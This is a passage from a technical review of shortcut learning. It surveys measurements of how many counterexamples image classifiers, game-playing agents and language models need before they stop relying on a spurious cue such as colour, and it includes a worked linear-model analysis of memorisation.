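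To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly, and many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, the agents that chose the green line should also be the ones that chose the yellow gem over the red line. The two preferences did tend to go together, with an R² of 0.56, meaning that one accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. This is good support for the channel explanation, but it leaves a lot unexplained. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem.

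Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the behaviour arises mainly through colour, but their explanation leaves a role for shape. In the green channel, a green line and a yellow gem are equally bright. An agent that used only this channel could tell them apart only by outline or size, so if it reliably chose the line, it had learned something about the line's form.

Another result does not fit at all, and the researchers have no explanation for it. They trained 100 agents to find a red line, visible in only one colour channel, on a black background. They expected all the agents to generalise as intended, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they split about evenly.

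They also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one of the 512 strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still moving efficiently. Colour therefore doesn't dominate when the colour difference is slight (white and yellow differ only in the blue channel). A designer who trained only 100 agents would have an 82% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs once in 512 agents.

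### Why colour usually wins

Researchers have proposed three main explanations: the colour rule is simpler, colour is easier to extract from the pixels, or colour accounts for more of the variation between images. A solid patch of colour usually has all three advantages, so researchers need experiments that separate them to decide between the explanations.

Scimeca and colleagues favour simplicity as the explanation. They estimated the complexity of each attribute by finding the smallest version of their ResNet that could learn it with less than 1% training error. To measure how stable each solution was, they took a network that used one attribute, shifted its weights by a random amount, retrained it on paired data and recorded how large the shift had to be before the network used a different attribute.

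| Attribute | Smallest network that learned it | Rank by preference | Rank by stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1,200 weights | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 weights | 2 | 3 |
| Shape | 17,600 weights | 3 | 2 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 weights | 4 | 4 |

Networks that used colour kept using it even after large shifts, while the others drifted towards colour. Scimeca and colleagues link this to a theoretical limit on the probability *p*(*f*) that random weights produce a rule *f*:

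*p*(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*·*K*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the length of the shortest description of the rule, and *a* and *b* are constants that do not depend on the rule. Complex rules must therefore be rare among random networks. The limit does not guarantee that simple rules are common, although the researchers' measurements suggest that the colour rule is common.

The order of complexity matches the order of preference exactly, but with four attributes this would happen by chance once in 24 times. The order of stability doesn't match, because it puts shape ahead of scale. The size of the smallest successful network also depends on how much processing a network needs to extract the attribute from the pixels, so it doesn't measure simplicity alone and could equally support the second explanation.

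In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's *predictivity* (how reliably it indicates the label) from its *availability* (how easily a model can extract it). They generated data from two hidden numbers, each of which predicted the label 90% of the time, and mixed them into inputs of 100 numbers. Making one hidden number larger in the mix was enough for networks to rely more on it than on the other. If it was much larger, networks could rely more on it even when it predicted the label less well. The rules linking each hidden number to the label were equally simple, so simplicity cannot explain this.

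The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and the colour of each gave a clue to the label. A ResNet-18 relied on whichever object covered more pixels. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour improved accuracy on birds shown against the wrong background.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, tested whether colour has a special advantage. They defined each class by two items appearing together, drawn from three shapes, three textures and four coloured discs. They trained a ResNet-18 on five classes at a time, then showed it new combinations to see which item decided the answer. The network's preference for an item rose with the number of pixels in it. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest items, the order of preference reversed.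 With size taken into account, the network had no preference for colour, shape or texture.

In these images, a separate disc carried the colour, not the shape itself. In the usual version of the test, the shape is coloured, so colour takes up more of the image than the outline does. Every pixel of a solid red square shows the colour, but only those near the edge show the outline. This would explain why models usually rely on colour, without their having any special preference for it.

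Ease of extraction is a useful explanation only if researchers measure it before training. Otherwise, calling a feature "available" may just mean that the network ended up using it. Pixel counts can be measured before training, and Hermann and Lampinen trained probes on networks with random weights. In those untrained networks, colour was the easiest attribute to read, then shape, then texture, and the trained networks preferred them in the same order.

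The third explanation is variance, which researchers can calculate from the images alone. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* attributes 25.43% of the pixel variance in a two-colour set of digits to differences between the average red and average green image, and 16.61% to differences between the average low digit (0–4) and the average high digit (5–9). The network learned colour before it learned the digits.

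These figures greatly understate colour's advantage. Since 90% of low digits are red and 90% of high digits are green, sorting the images by digit also largely sorts them by colour. Even if the digits' outlines made no difference, sorting by digit would account for (0.9 − 0.1)² = 64% of colour's share, or about 16.3% of the variance. That leaves only about 0.3 percentage points for the outlines. If every low digit were red and every high digit green, the two shares would be identical, because sorting by either attribute would give the same groups. A designer should therefore calculate the shares on images in which the attributes vary independently.

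The simple linear model from the start of the report shows how variance can turn into preference. Suppose that the colour input is *α* times as strong as the shape input, so that the score is *a·s* + *b·α·c*. Starting from zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, increases each weight in proportion to the strength of its input, which gives *b* = *α·a*. Since *c* = *s* in training, a perfect fit requires *a* + *α·b* = 1, and therefore *a* = 1/(1 + *α*²). On a blue square, where *s* = 1 and *c* = −1, the score is

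(1 − *α*²)/(1 + *α*²)

If colour is twice as strong as shape, the score is −0.6 and the model answers "circle". The two attributes contribute in the ratio 1 to *α*², which is the ratio of their variances. If they are equally strong, the score is zero, and small differences, such as those in the starting weights, determine the answer. The yellow line on a black background is similar because it is equally bright in the red and green channels, and the model's choice there did vary with the seed.

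Hermann and colleagues report that linear models are relatively unbiased, which seems to contradict this calculation. But in their experiments the two features sometimes disagreed during training, so the training data contained evidence about how to weigh them. Their theorem on linear networks compares outputs on the training distribution, not on conflict items. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* finds that even linear networks give more influence to the features of the largest groups in the data, provided the examples within each group vary enough.

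Pixel variance alone is still too crude an explanation. Wolff and Wolff varied the hue of a coloured disc at random while keeping its size fixed, and the network's preference for the disc fell. The extra variation in hue did not help to identify the class, so the relevant variance is *between* classes. Averaging pixels can also miss shape altogether when objects vary in position and angle, although a network may still be able to recognise the shape.

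Hill and colleagues' results are hard to explain from the images alone, because the same agent design favoured colour or shape depending on which other words it had learned. Ease of extraction can explain this if it means how easily the network can extract an attribute *at that point in its training*, since an agent that has learned 20 shape words can already recognise shapes. Of the three explanations, ease of extraction fits the most results, and variance gives a rough estimate of it for an untrained network.

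### When shape wins

If a network relies on the feature that is easiest to extract, it should use shape when the shape signal is strong and the competing signal is weak or unreliable. For instance, Wolff and Wolff's network preferred a plus sign to a blue disc until they made the disc large enough. Signal strength in the test images also matters, so the result of a conflict test can change even if the network does not.

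Wolff and Wolff demonstrated this with a widely used set of images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The texture covers the whole image, including the background, while the shape takes up only part of it. They gave modified versions of these images to a ResNet-50 already trained to classify photographs, and counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture.

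| Test images | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% |
| Texture removed from the background | 66.3% |
| Texture removed from the background, object at half size | 87.7% |

The same network would count as biased towards texture in the first row and towards shape in the other two. The last figure needs some caution, because the share of images the network classified by either attribute fell from 65.8% to 57.1%. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the method used to make these images does not separate shape from texture cleanly, so some contain ambiguous versions of both.

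## Adding counterexamples and measuring the threshold

To measure the threshold, the researcher trains the same network on sets that differ only in their number of counterexamples, gives each trained network the same conflict test, and plots accuracy against the number of counterexamples. For a set of 500 squares and 500 circles, a reasonable series of counts is 0, 2, 6, 20, 60, 200 and 500, half of them blue squares and half red circles. The nonzero counts roughly triple at each step because the researcher does not know in advance whether accuracy will rise at 5 counterexamples or at 150. Equal steps of 50 would concentrate the runs at high counts and could miss the whole rise. At 500, colour no longer predicts the label, so the score there is about the best this network can do on shape with 1,000 images. If that score is only 92%, a threshold criterion of 95% is too high.

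Each counterexample replaces a paired image, so the set stays at 1,000 images. If the researcher added 200 counterexamples to the original images instead, the network would have 20% more data and, with the same number of passes, 20% more training. An improvement could then come from the extra training rather than the broken pairing.

The number of passes through the training data also matters. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, trained BERT, an early language model, to predict whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy on ordinary test sentences levelled off after about three passes, but its accuracy on sentences that broke a misleading pattern in the training data kept rising until about the tenth. A researcher who stops training when ordinary accuracy levels off may therefore report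 a higher threshold than one who keeps going.

### How the criterion changes the threshold

Take again the model that needs 30 counterexamples to reach 75% on the conflict test and 300 to reach 95%. A simple S-shaped curve through these two points is

*A*/(1 − *A*) = (*n*/*n*₅₀)^*β*

Here *A* is the accuracy, *n* is the counterexample count, *n*₅₀ is the count at which accuracy reaches 50%, and *β* sets how steep the curve is. The two points give *n*₅₀ ≈ 8 and *β* ≈ 0.8, and the curve then gives a threshold for any criterion:

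| Criterion | Counterexamples needed | Share of 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.8% |
| 75% | 30 | 3% |
| 90% | 118 | 11.8% |
| 95% | 300 | 30% |

Moving the criterion from 50% to 90% multiplies the threshold by 9^(1/*β*), which is about 15 here and would be about 4 on a curve twice as steep. Two laboratories with identical networks and data could therefore correctly report thresholds of 8 and 118 if one used the 50% criterion and the other used 90%.

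The right criterion depends on the purpose. With two shapes and two colours, a network at 50% follows shape as often as colour, so this criterion suits a study of preferences. Someone who wants to rely on the network will want 90% or 95%. Researchers should choose the criterion before seeing the curve, because afterwards they can easily pick the number that gives the more appealing result.

The researcher also needs a rule for handling lucky scores. A network whose true accuracy is 88% will score at least 90% on a 200-item test about one time in five. If the researcher reports the smallest number of counterexamples at which the network passes, a few lucky runs will lower the measured threshold. Requiring the network to pass at the next larger number tested as well removes most of these cases.

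### Sampling error and differences between runs

For a test with *N* items, the standard error of the measured accuracy *A* is √(*A*(1 − *A*)/*N*). With 200 conflict items and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points either way. Near 90%, the standard error falls to 2.1 points.

The 90% threshold is less precise than the 50% threshold, despite the smaller error in accuracy, because the curve is flatter there and a small error in accuracy corresponds to a large error in the count. On the curve above, one standard error either way puts the 50% threshold between 6 and 9 counterexamples and the 90% threshold between 88 and 158. If a computer draws the test images, adding more takes little extra work, and 2,000 images reduce the standard error near 50% to 1.1 points.

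Here too, an average can hide differences between trained networks, and extra test images don't reduce those differences. If five of ten networks switch from colour to shape at 20 counterexamples and the other five at 200, average accuracy stays near 50% between those counts, so the researcher should report a threshold for each network. The seed should also determine which images become counterexamples, since one odd image can matter a lot when there are only two or six. Ten seeds at each of the seven counts make 70 training runs, which is practical for a small network.

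### Measurements with shape and colour

DiagViB-6 comes closest to measuring a threshold for shape against colour. Accuracy on shape rose from 0% to 98% when 5% of the training examples were counterexamples to the hue pairing. Eulig and colleagues also tested 10% and 20%, and from 10% upwards only texture was still vulnerable to shortcuts. They tested nothing between 0 and 5%, so for any accuracy criterion up to 98%, the result shows only that the threshold lies between 1 and 2,190 counterexamples.

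The same network did much worse when its counterexamples were whole new combinations and it was tested on other combinations it had never seen. When the task was to identify size and the shortcut was hue, it scored 1% with no new combinations, then 19%, 42% and 53% with one, two and three. If all the combinations are equally common, counterexamples make up 25%, 40% and 50% of those three training sets, so the network still got nearly half of the test wrong when half of its training images were counterexamples. A threshold therefore also depends on whether the conflict test repeats combinations from training.

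Lovering and Pavlick tried a smaller share of counterexamples, using their 18 artificial categories of shape, layout and edge style, with 1,000 training images each. They gave each category its own colour, which appeared in 5.6% (one in 18, which is chance), 90%, 99% or 100% of its images. The remaining images got one of the other 17 colours at random. At 99%, each category has about 10 counterexamples, for a total of about 180. There are 306 ways to pair a category with another category's colour, so 180 random images would on average leave more than half of these pairings without an example.

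For the test, they made minimal pairs by drawing 1,000 random arrangements of objects and rendering each one in every category. They compared three pretrained image encoders, whose weights they left unchanged, with two networks they trained from scratch, and fitted a linear classifier on top of each.

Without a colour pairing, the models got about 98% of the test images right. At 99% pairing, the pretrained encoders still got about 75% right, where guessing would give 5.6%. Even at 100% pairing, their predictions matched the shape rather than the colour about half the time. The networks trained from scratch did worse.

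In these real data, the number of counterexamples the pretrained encoders need depends on the criterion. They need roughly none to meet a 50% criterion. About 180 are enough for 75%, and more than 180 are needed for 90%.

The result is impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The encoders had already learned to represent shapes from large collections of photographs, so only the linear classifier had to learn from the 180 counterexamples. Lovering and Pavlick think that pretraining had also given the encoders a preference for shape over colour. They warn against reading the fall from 98% to 75% as evidence that the models lack separate concepts. A naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical model that represents each attribute explicitly, could show a similar fall, because colour is good evidence for the category when the pairing holds 99% of the time. Their probe and ablation tests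 examine more directly whether the models have separate concepts.

### How much varied data produces a shape bias

Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, report much smaller numbers that are easy to mistake for thresholds. They trained networks to name objects by shape and measured how many categories, and how many examples of each, the networks needed before they also grouped completely new objects by shape.

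Feinman and Lake based their design on an experiment in which psychologists taught toddlers four new object names over seven weeks. They gave each category one shape and shuffled the colours and textures at random. They then showed the network an object with a new shape, colour and texture, along with three others: one that matched it only in shape, one only in colour and one only in texture. They defined the network's choice as the object that produced internal activations most similar to those for the first object. A network had a substantial shape bias if it chose the shape match in at least 70% of 1,000 trials, where chance is 33%.

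| Network | Categories | Examples of each | Total | Chose the shape match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, attributes supplied separately | 2 | 6 | 12 | 71% |
| Simple network, attributes supplied separately | 4 | 3 | 12 | 80% |
| Convolutional network, images | 4 | 12 | 48 | 70% |
| Convolutional network, images | 8 | 6 | 48 | 75% |
| Convolutional network, images | 32 | 3 | 96 | 74% |

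Twelve objects, or 48 pictures, are very few, but the experiment measures how much varied data it takes to create a preference for shape, not how many counterexamples it takes to overturn a colour shortcut. The shuffling broke any link between colour and name from the beginning, so a network gained nothing by following colour. In a set of 1,000 images with 20 counterexamples, following colour still works on the other 980.

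The two quantities may still be related. In additional experiments, Feinman and Lake trained networks on categories defined by colour, and a colour bias appeared with less data than a shape bias. This fits the finding that image networks usually favour colour over shape, and it suggests that a network may need fewer counterexamples when colour is the target and shape is the shortcut than in the reverse case.

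### Agents in games

When training a game-playing agent, a counterexample is a level in which the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different places. Langosco and colleagues used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When they moved the coin to a random place, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level.

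The researchers then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some of the training levels. Randomizing the coin in just 2% of levels made the agents miss it far less often, and larger shares helped more. The researchers counted dying or getting stuck separately from reaching the end without the coin. Only the second kind of failure shows that the agent is following the shortcut.

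They also measured how often an agent hits the coin by accident, by making the coin invisible. Even agents trained only with the coin on the far right did slightly better than this baseline, so they were not ignoring the coin completely. A conflict test for agents needs this kind of baseline because a score above zero may only mean that the coin was in the way.

Langosco and colleagues didn't try any share between 0 and 2%, so the CoinRun threshold could be much lower than 2%. In a related experiment, they trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. They placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and made this region larger from one training set to the next. The agents kept using the corner as a shortcut until the region was quite large. In many of the training levels, the cheese wasn't exactly in the corner, but heading for the corner still brought the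 agent close to it, so these levels were weak counterexamples.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, made the most thorough measurement for agents. They varied the share of counterexample levels from 0.001% to 10%, and added agents with 0% and 100% for comparison. They built three small mazes:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The agent earns a reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner.
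- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually lies on a dish, and in the counterexamples the two are in different places.
- **Keys and chests.** The agent earns a reward for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. Most levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The counterexamples have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it is a waste of time.

With ordinary training, which draws levels at random, agents needed about 10% counterexamples in the corner and chest mazes and about 1% in the dish maze. With fewer, they still performed well in the usual levels but followed the shortcut in the counterexamples. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish maze.

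A short argument in the paper shows why a small share of counterexamples can fail to remove the shortcut. Suppose the reward in each level ranges from 0 to 1, and a share *α* of the levels are counterexamples. An agent that follows the shortcut perfectly loses nothing in the other levels and at most 1 in each counterexample, so its average loss is at most *α*. If training only gets within *ε* of the best possible average reward, and *α* is no larger than *ε*, this agent counts as successfully trained. The argument proves only that this outcome is possible. It doesn't predict the threshold, which also depends on which rule the agent learns more readily.

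Abdel Sadek and colleagues address this problem by choosing levels by *regret*, the difference between the best possible reward in a level and the reward the agent gets. An agent that always runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. A program that selects high-regret levels will replay the ones with the cheese elsewhere, even if no one has identified the shortcut. The researchers prove that an agent whose worst-case regret is within *ε* of the minimum also comes within *ε* of the best possible reward under any new mix of levels.

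Choosing levels by regret lowered the threshold in most cases. In the corner maze, every version of the method worked with 1% counterexamples, and some worked with fewer. The best version also made small random edits to the levels and calculated each level's maximum reward exactly. It worked in all three mazes at every share of counterexamples above zero, including 0.001%.

The maximum reward can be calculated exactly in a small maze but rarely elsewhere. The more realistic versions estimated it as the highest reward the agent had ever achieved in a level. This made the estimated regret too low in the chest maze, because an agent seldom does well in a counterexample level by luck. One of the regret-based methods did worse there than ordinary training.

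Choosing levels by regret reduces the share of counterexamples that the pool must contain, but counterexamples make up a much larger share of the agent's training because the program keeps selecting them. The result therefore does not show that an agent can learn the intended goal from 0.001% of its experience. It is still useful to a designer, who usually controls the pool and may not know what the shortcut is.

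### Text models

Some of the most systematic threshold measurements come from 2020 language models, which were tiny by current standards. The exact numbers are now mainly of historical interest, but the experimental designs are still good.

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, paired a grammatical attribute of a sentence, the target, with a superficial one, the shortcut. In one task, every training sentence labelled 1 had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while sentences labelled 0 had neither. Pairing each of four grammatical attributes with each of five superficial ones gave 20 tasks. The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences (10, 30 or 100) with counterexamples.

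They tested 13 versions of the language model RoBERTa, which differed mainly in the amount of text used to pretrain them. They first checked that each version could learn each attribute alone, and left out any combination of version and attribute that failed. The study took 3,471 training runs. The score ran from −1 for a model that always followed the shortcut to +1 for one that always followed grammar.

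| Words read beforehand | Share at which grammar overtook the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 1 million | the change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| about 30 billion | already partly so at 0% |

Most of the weaker models could recognise the grammatical attributes well when nothing competed with them. Training on more text mainly made the models more likely to rely on grammar when other attributes competed with it, and this lowered the threshold.

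The choice of shortcut also mattered. Most models followed grammar rather than sentence length without any counterexamples, but they relied much more on capitalisation. When the shortcut was whether a sentence was in title case and the target was whether it had an irregular past verb, the largest model needed 10 counterexamples in 10,000, and the models trained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

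Tu and colleagues looked for counterexamples already in ordinary data. In a set of 393,000 sentence pairs, the second sentence usually follows from the first if the two share most of their words. This pattern fails for a pair such as "The judge who met the senator resigned" and "The senator resigned". The set has 727 counterexamples (0.19%) in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but doesn't follow from it. On a separate test of such pairs, a model without pretraining scored 49.9%, about the same as guessing, while the best pretrained model scored 77.1%.

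To check that the counterexamples were responsible, Tu and colleagues removed them from the training data, starting with the pairs that shared the most words. Accuracy on the test fell, and once they had removed 6.4%, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing. Removing the same number of pairs at random did not cause a similar drop. The 6.4% appears to be a share of the whole training set, which would make it about 25,000 pairs. If so, the models were also learning from pairs that shared most but not all of their words, and 727 undercounts the useful examples.

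A second task shows that some counterexamples are much harder to learn from. The models had to decide whether two questions meant the same thing, and the shortcut was to check whether they used the same words. Only 247 of 364,000 pairs broke this pattern. The best pretrained model scored 42.6% on the conflict test, barely above the 40.6% scored without pretraining. Tu and colleagues then trained models directly on 11,990 examples from each conflict test. The models quickly reached 100% on the sentence pairs but struggled to reach 90% on the questions, which were longer and had more complicated grammar.

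Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, proposed two predictors of whether a model will use an attribute: how easily a probe can read it after pretraining, and how much evidence for it the new training data contain. On this view, a model needs more counterexamples when the target attribute is hard for a probe to read. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the idea to models that learn from rewards instead of labelled examples.

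### How few examples create a false association

A researcher can also count how many examples it takes to create a shortcut, rather than break one. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a meaningless pattern, such as a small square in one corner or a faint layer of random noise, to a few training images from a single class. They used three standard image sets with 50,000 or 60,000 training images each and trained five networks per condition.

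They measured the association by adding the pattern to the test images and counting how often this raised the network's estimated probability of the chosen class by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images were enough to clearly increase this count in all three sets. Patterns that covered the whole image usually had more effect than small ones in a corner.

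The effect was similar but less consistent with natural backgrounds. The researchers removed every training image with a particular setting, such as autumn, from a set of photographs, then put back ten that all showed the same kind of object. In five of nine trials, those ten images made a pretrained network significantly more likely to predict that object in other autumn scenes.

Differences between the two measurements explain much of why three images can create an association when hundreds may fail to break one. The noise pattern appeared in only one class, so no training image contradicted the association, whereas a blue square is outnumbered by hundreds of blue circles. The criterion for creating an association was also much easier to meet, since a rise of 10 points in the estimated probability often leaves the network's answer unchanged. Accuracy on test images with the pattern fell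 noticeably only after about 10 to 100 altered images. Accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed, so the usual check would not have revealed the problem.

If 20 blue squares added as counterexamples come from a different camera or drawing program than the other images, a network could learn to associate some trace of that source with the label "square". It would then pass a conflict test whose blue squares come from the same source, without having learned anything more about shape.

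### Whether there is a general number

The table below lists the main measurements. It gives only the share of counterexamples for studies that did not report the size of their training set or that drew new levels throughout training.

| Study | Target and shortcut | Model | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eulig and colleagues | Digit shape, hue | ResNet-18 from scratch | None stated | 0% correct with none, 98% with 5% (about 2,190) |
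| Lovering and Pavlick | Category of object pattern, colour | Pretrained encoders | None stated | About 50% with none, 75% with 1% (about 180) |
| Langosco and colleagues | Coin, right-hand end | CoinRun agent | None stated | Large improvement with 2% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese, corner | Maze agent, ordinary training | High reward in conflict levels | About 10% |
| Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Cheese, dish | Maze agent, ordinary training | High reward in conflict levels | About 1% |
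| Warstadt and colleagues | Grammar, superficial attribute | RoBERTa, 1 billion words | Grammar overtakes the shortcut | 0.1% to 0.3% (10 to 30) |
| Warstadt and colleagues | Grammar, superficial attribute | RoBERTa, 10 or 100 million words | Grammar overtakes the shortcut | 0.3% to 1% (30 to 100) |
| Tu and colleagues | Whether a sentence follows, shared words | Best pretrained model | None stated | 77% correct with 0.19% (727) |

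The table does not support a general threshold. The share of counterexamples that made a clear difference ranges from about 0.1% to 10%, and the count from about 10 to 2,190. The results behind these ranges are not directly comparable, since four of the eight rows have no criterion and some of the others use a loose one. A 1% rule of thumb would be about right for the dish maze but wrong by a factor of ten for the corner maze, although both experiments used the same kind of agent and training method.

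Comparisons within a study are more informative because less changes at once. Warstadt and colleagues' models had a threshold roughly three times lower after pretraining on a billion words than after 10 million or 100 million. The same models needed counterexamples to ignore capitalisation but not to ignore sentence length. A threshold therefore applies only to a particular combination of model, target, shortcut, training method and criterion. Thresholds vary partly because features differ in availability, as Hermann and colleagues describe.

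None of these studies gives a minimum number of counterexamples for separating shape from colour. Filling the gap in the DiagViB-6 measurement would take little compute. Training the same ResNet-18 with about 4, 13, 44, 130, 440 and 1,300 counterexamples, with several seeds at each count, would probably locate its threshold to within a factor of about three.

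## Why a few counterexamples are often ignored

A network that classifies by colour can memorise the few counterexamples in its training set, recognising each blue square by a detail found in no other image, such as a speck of noise or the square's exact position. Its training error is then zero, so further training does little to make it learn shape. A new blue square lacks the memorised details, so the network classifies it as a circle.

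Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, demonstrated this by adding and removing such details. They trained a linear model on a target feature that always matched the label and a shortcut that matched the label in 90% of examples. They scaled up the shortcut fivefold to make it easier to learn. The model learned the shortcut first, then shifted to the target because it had no other way to get the remaining 10% right. It then classified new counterexamples correctly. When they added random inputs that differed from example to example, the model again reached zero training error, but it used those inputs to fit the 10% and failed on new counterexamples.

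Deep networks show signs of the same behaviour. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found a small set of neurons that strongly affected accuracy on the counterexamples in the training set and hardly affected accuracy on the common examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) looked for training images that were unusually sensitive to perturbation once training had converged. In a set of 4,795 bird photographs, the method flagged about 70% of the 240 birds on the wrong background, but only 3.5% to 7.3% of the others. Most of the flagged images were still ordinary ones. This result fits memorisation but doesn't prove it.

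An experiment with network size gives more direct evidence. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, trained networks to tell whether a celebrity was blond, using photographs that included few blond men. They weighted the images so that each combination of hair colour and gender counted equally. The smallest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% in training and 25.6% in testing. Larger networks made no training errors, but their worst-group test error rose above 60%. The network with the least room to memorise therefore did best on new exceptions. Without the weighting, however, networks of every size did badly on the worst group, so a small network is not enough by itself.

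### A worked example

We can calculate exactly how many counterexamples a linear model will memorise before it switches to shape, if the model has one input for shape, one for colour and one for a detail unique to each counterexample. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements of any real network.

The shape input has size 1 and always supports the correct label. The colour input has size *B* and supports the correct label on the common examples but the wrong one on the *k* counterexamples. Each counterexample also has a private detail, an input of size *s* that is zero on every other image (*s* no longer stands for the shape input). Let *a* be the amount that shape contributes to the score for the correct label, and *b* the amount that colour contributes on a common example. Training has to bring the score for the correct label to 1 on every training image.

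Assume that the model fits the common examples without using private details of their own. On these examples

*a* + *b* = 1

so *b* is the share of the decision that rests on colour. On a counterexample, colour counts against the correct label, and shape and colour together give only *a* − *b* = 1 − 2*b*. The private detail has to supply the missing 2*b*.

Many values of *b* satisfy these conditions. Assume that training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. Each weight is a contribution divided by the size of its input: 1 − *b* for shape, *b*/*B* for colour and 2*b*/*s* for each private detail. The sum is

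(1 − *b*)² + *b*²/*B*² + 4*k*·*b*²/*s*²

The three terms are the costs of using shape, using colour and memorising the exceptions. Setting the derivative with respect to *b* to zero gives 1 − *b* = *b*·(1/*B*² + 4*k*/*s*²), and therefore

*b* = 1/(1 + 1/*B*² + 4*k*/*s*²)

On a new conflict item the private details contribute nothing, because the model has put no weight on details it has never seen. The score is 1 − 2*b*, which is positive when *b* is below one half. Shape therefore wins when

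*k* > *s*²·(1 − 1/*B*²)/4

If colour is five times as strong as shape (*B* = 5) and the private details have size 10, the tie comes at 24 counterexamples.

| Counterexamples | Share resting on colour (*b*) | Supplied by each private detail | Score on a new conflict item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | none | −0.92 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.39 | −0.39 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 0.66 | +0.34 |

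With ten counterexamples, the model gets every training image right, but its accuracy on the conflict test stays at 0%. The ten do cut colour's share from 0.96 to 0.69. This change would show in the model's scores, which is a reason to record them along with its answers.

The assumption about small weights comes from how gradient descent behaves. When a linear model can classify its training data perfectly, gradient descent with the standard loss slowly approaches the direction of the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This score is called the margin, and these weights are called the *max-margin* solution. Requiring a score of at least 1 instead of exactly 1 does not change *b* here.

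### What raises or lowers the threshold

In this model, the threshold is a number of counterexamples rather than a fraction of the training set, because the formula does not include the training set's size. The tie comes at 24 counterexamples whether there are 1,000 or 100,000 other images.

This depends only slightly on the assumption that the model doesn't use private details to fit the common examples. If every image has a private detail of size 10 and the model can use all of them, the same calculation gives a tie at about 18 counterexamples in a set of 100 images, 23 in a set of 1,000 and 24 in a set of 10,000.

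The threshold rises as colour becomes more visible, but soon levels off. It is zero when colour and shape are equally strong, about 19 at *B* = 2, and 24 at *B* = 5. It never exceeds *s*²/4, or 25, however bright the colour. Making the private details easier to memorise, by contrast, can raise the threshold without limit. At *B* = 5, doubling their size from 10 to 20 raises it from 24 to 96.

Strengthening shape lowers the threshold much more than weakening colour does. If the shape input has size *A* instead of 1, the threshold becomes *s*²·(1/*A*² − 1/*B*²)/4. Halving the strength of colour from 5 to 2.5 lowers the threshold from 24 to 21, while doubling the strength of shape instead lowers it to about 5. This would explain why Warstadt and colleagues' language models needed fewer counterexamples after more pretraining, if pretraining made the grammatical attributes easier to extract.

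Only distinct counterexamples count. Ten copies of the same blue square contain the same detail that no other image has, so memorising all ten takes no more weight than memorising one.

The formula also predicts that the model's answers to all conflict items switch at the same moment, but measured curves usually rise gradually. Real squares vary in how clear their outlines are, and a new image can resemble a memorised one by chance.

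### A proof about margins

*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proved a closely related result for a linear model with a target input of size 1, a shortcut input of size *B* and *d* − 2 inputs of random noise. No noise input belongs to a single example, but each example's noise pattern can still serve as its private detail. The model can add up the noise patterns of the *k* counterexamples, each multiplied by its label, and use the sum as its weights on the noise inputs. This raises the score of each counterexample in proportion to *d*. It also changes the other examples' scores by random amounts, but these grow only as √*d*, so with enough noise inputs the benefit far outweighs the disturbance. The squared length of each noise pattern is about *d*, so *d* corresponds to *s*².

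For a large enough training set of *n* examples, the theorem gives three conditions under which the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut than on the target, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3*n*):

*k* < *n*/10,  *d* ≥ *C*₁·*k*·log(3*n*),  *B* > *C*₂·√(*d*/*k*)

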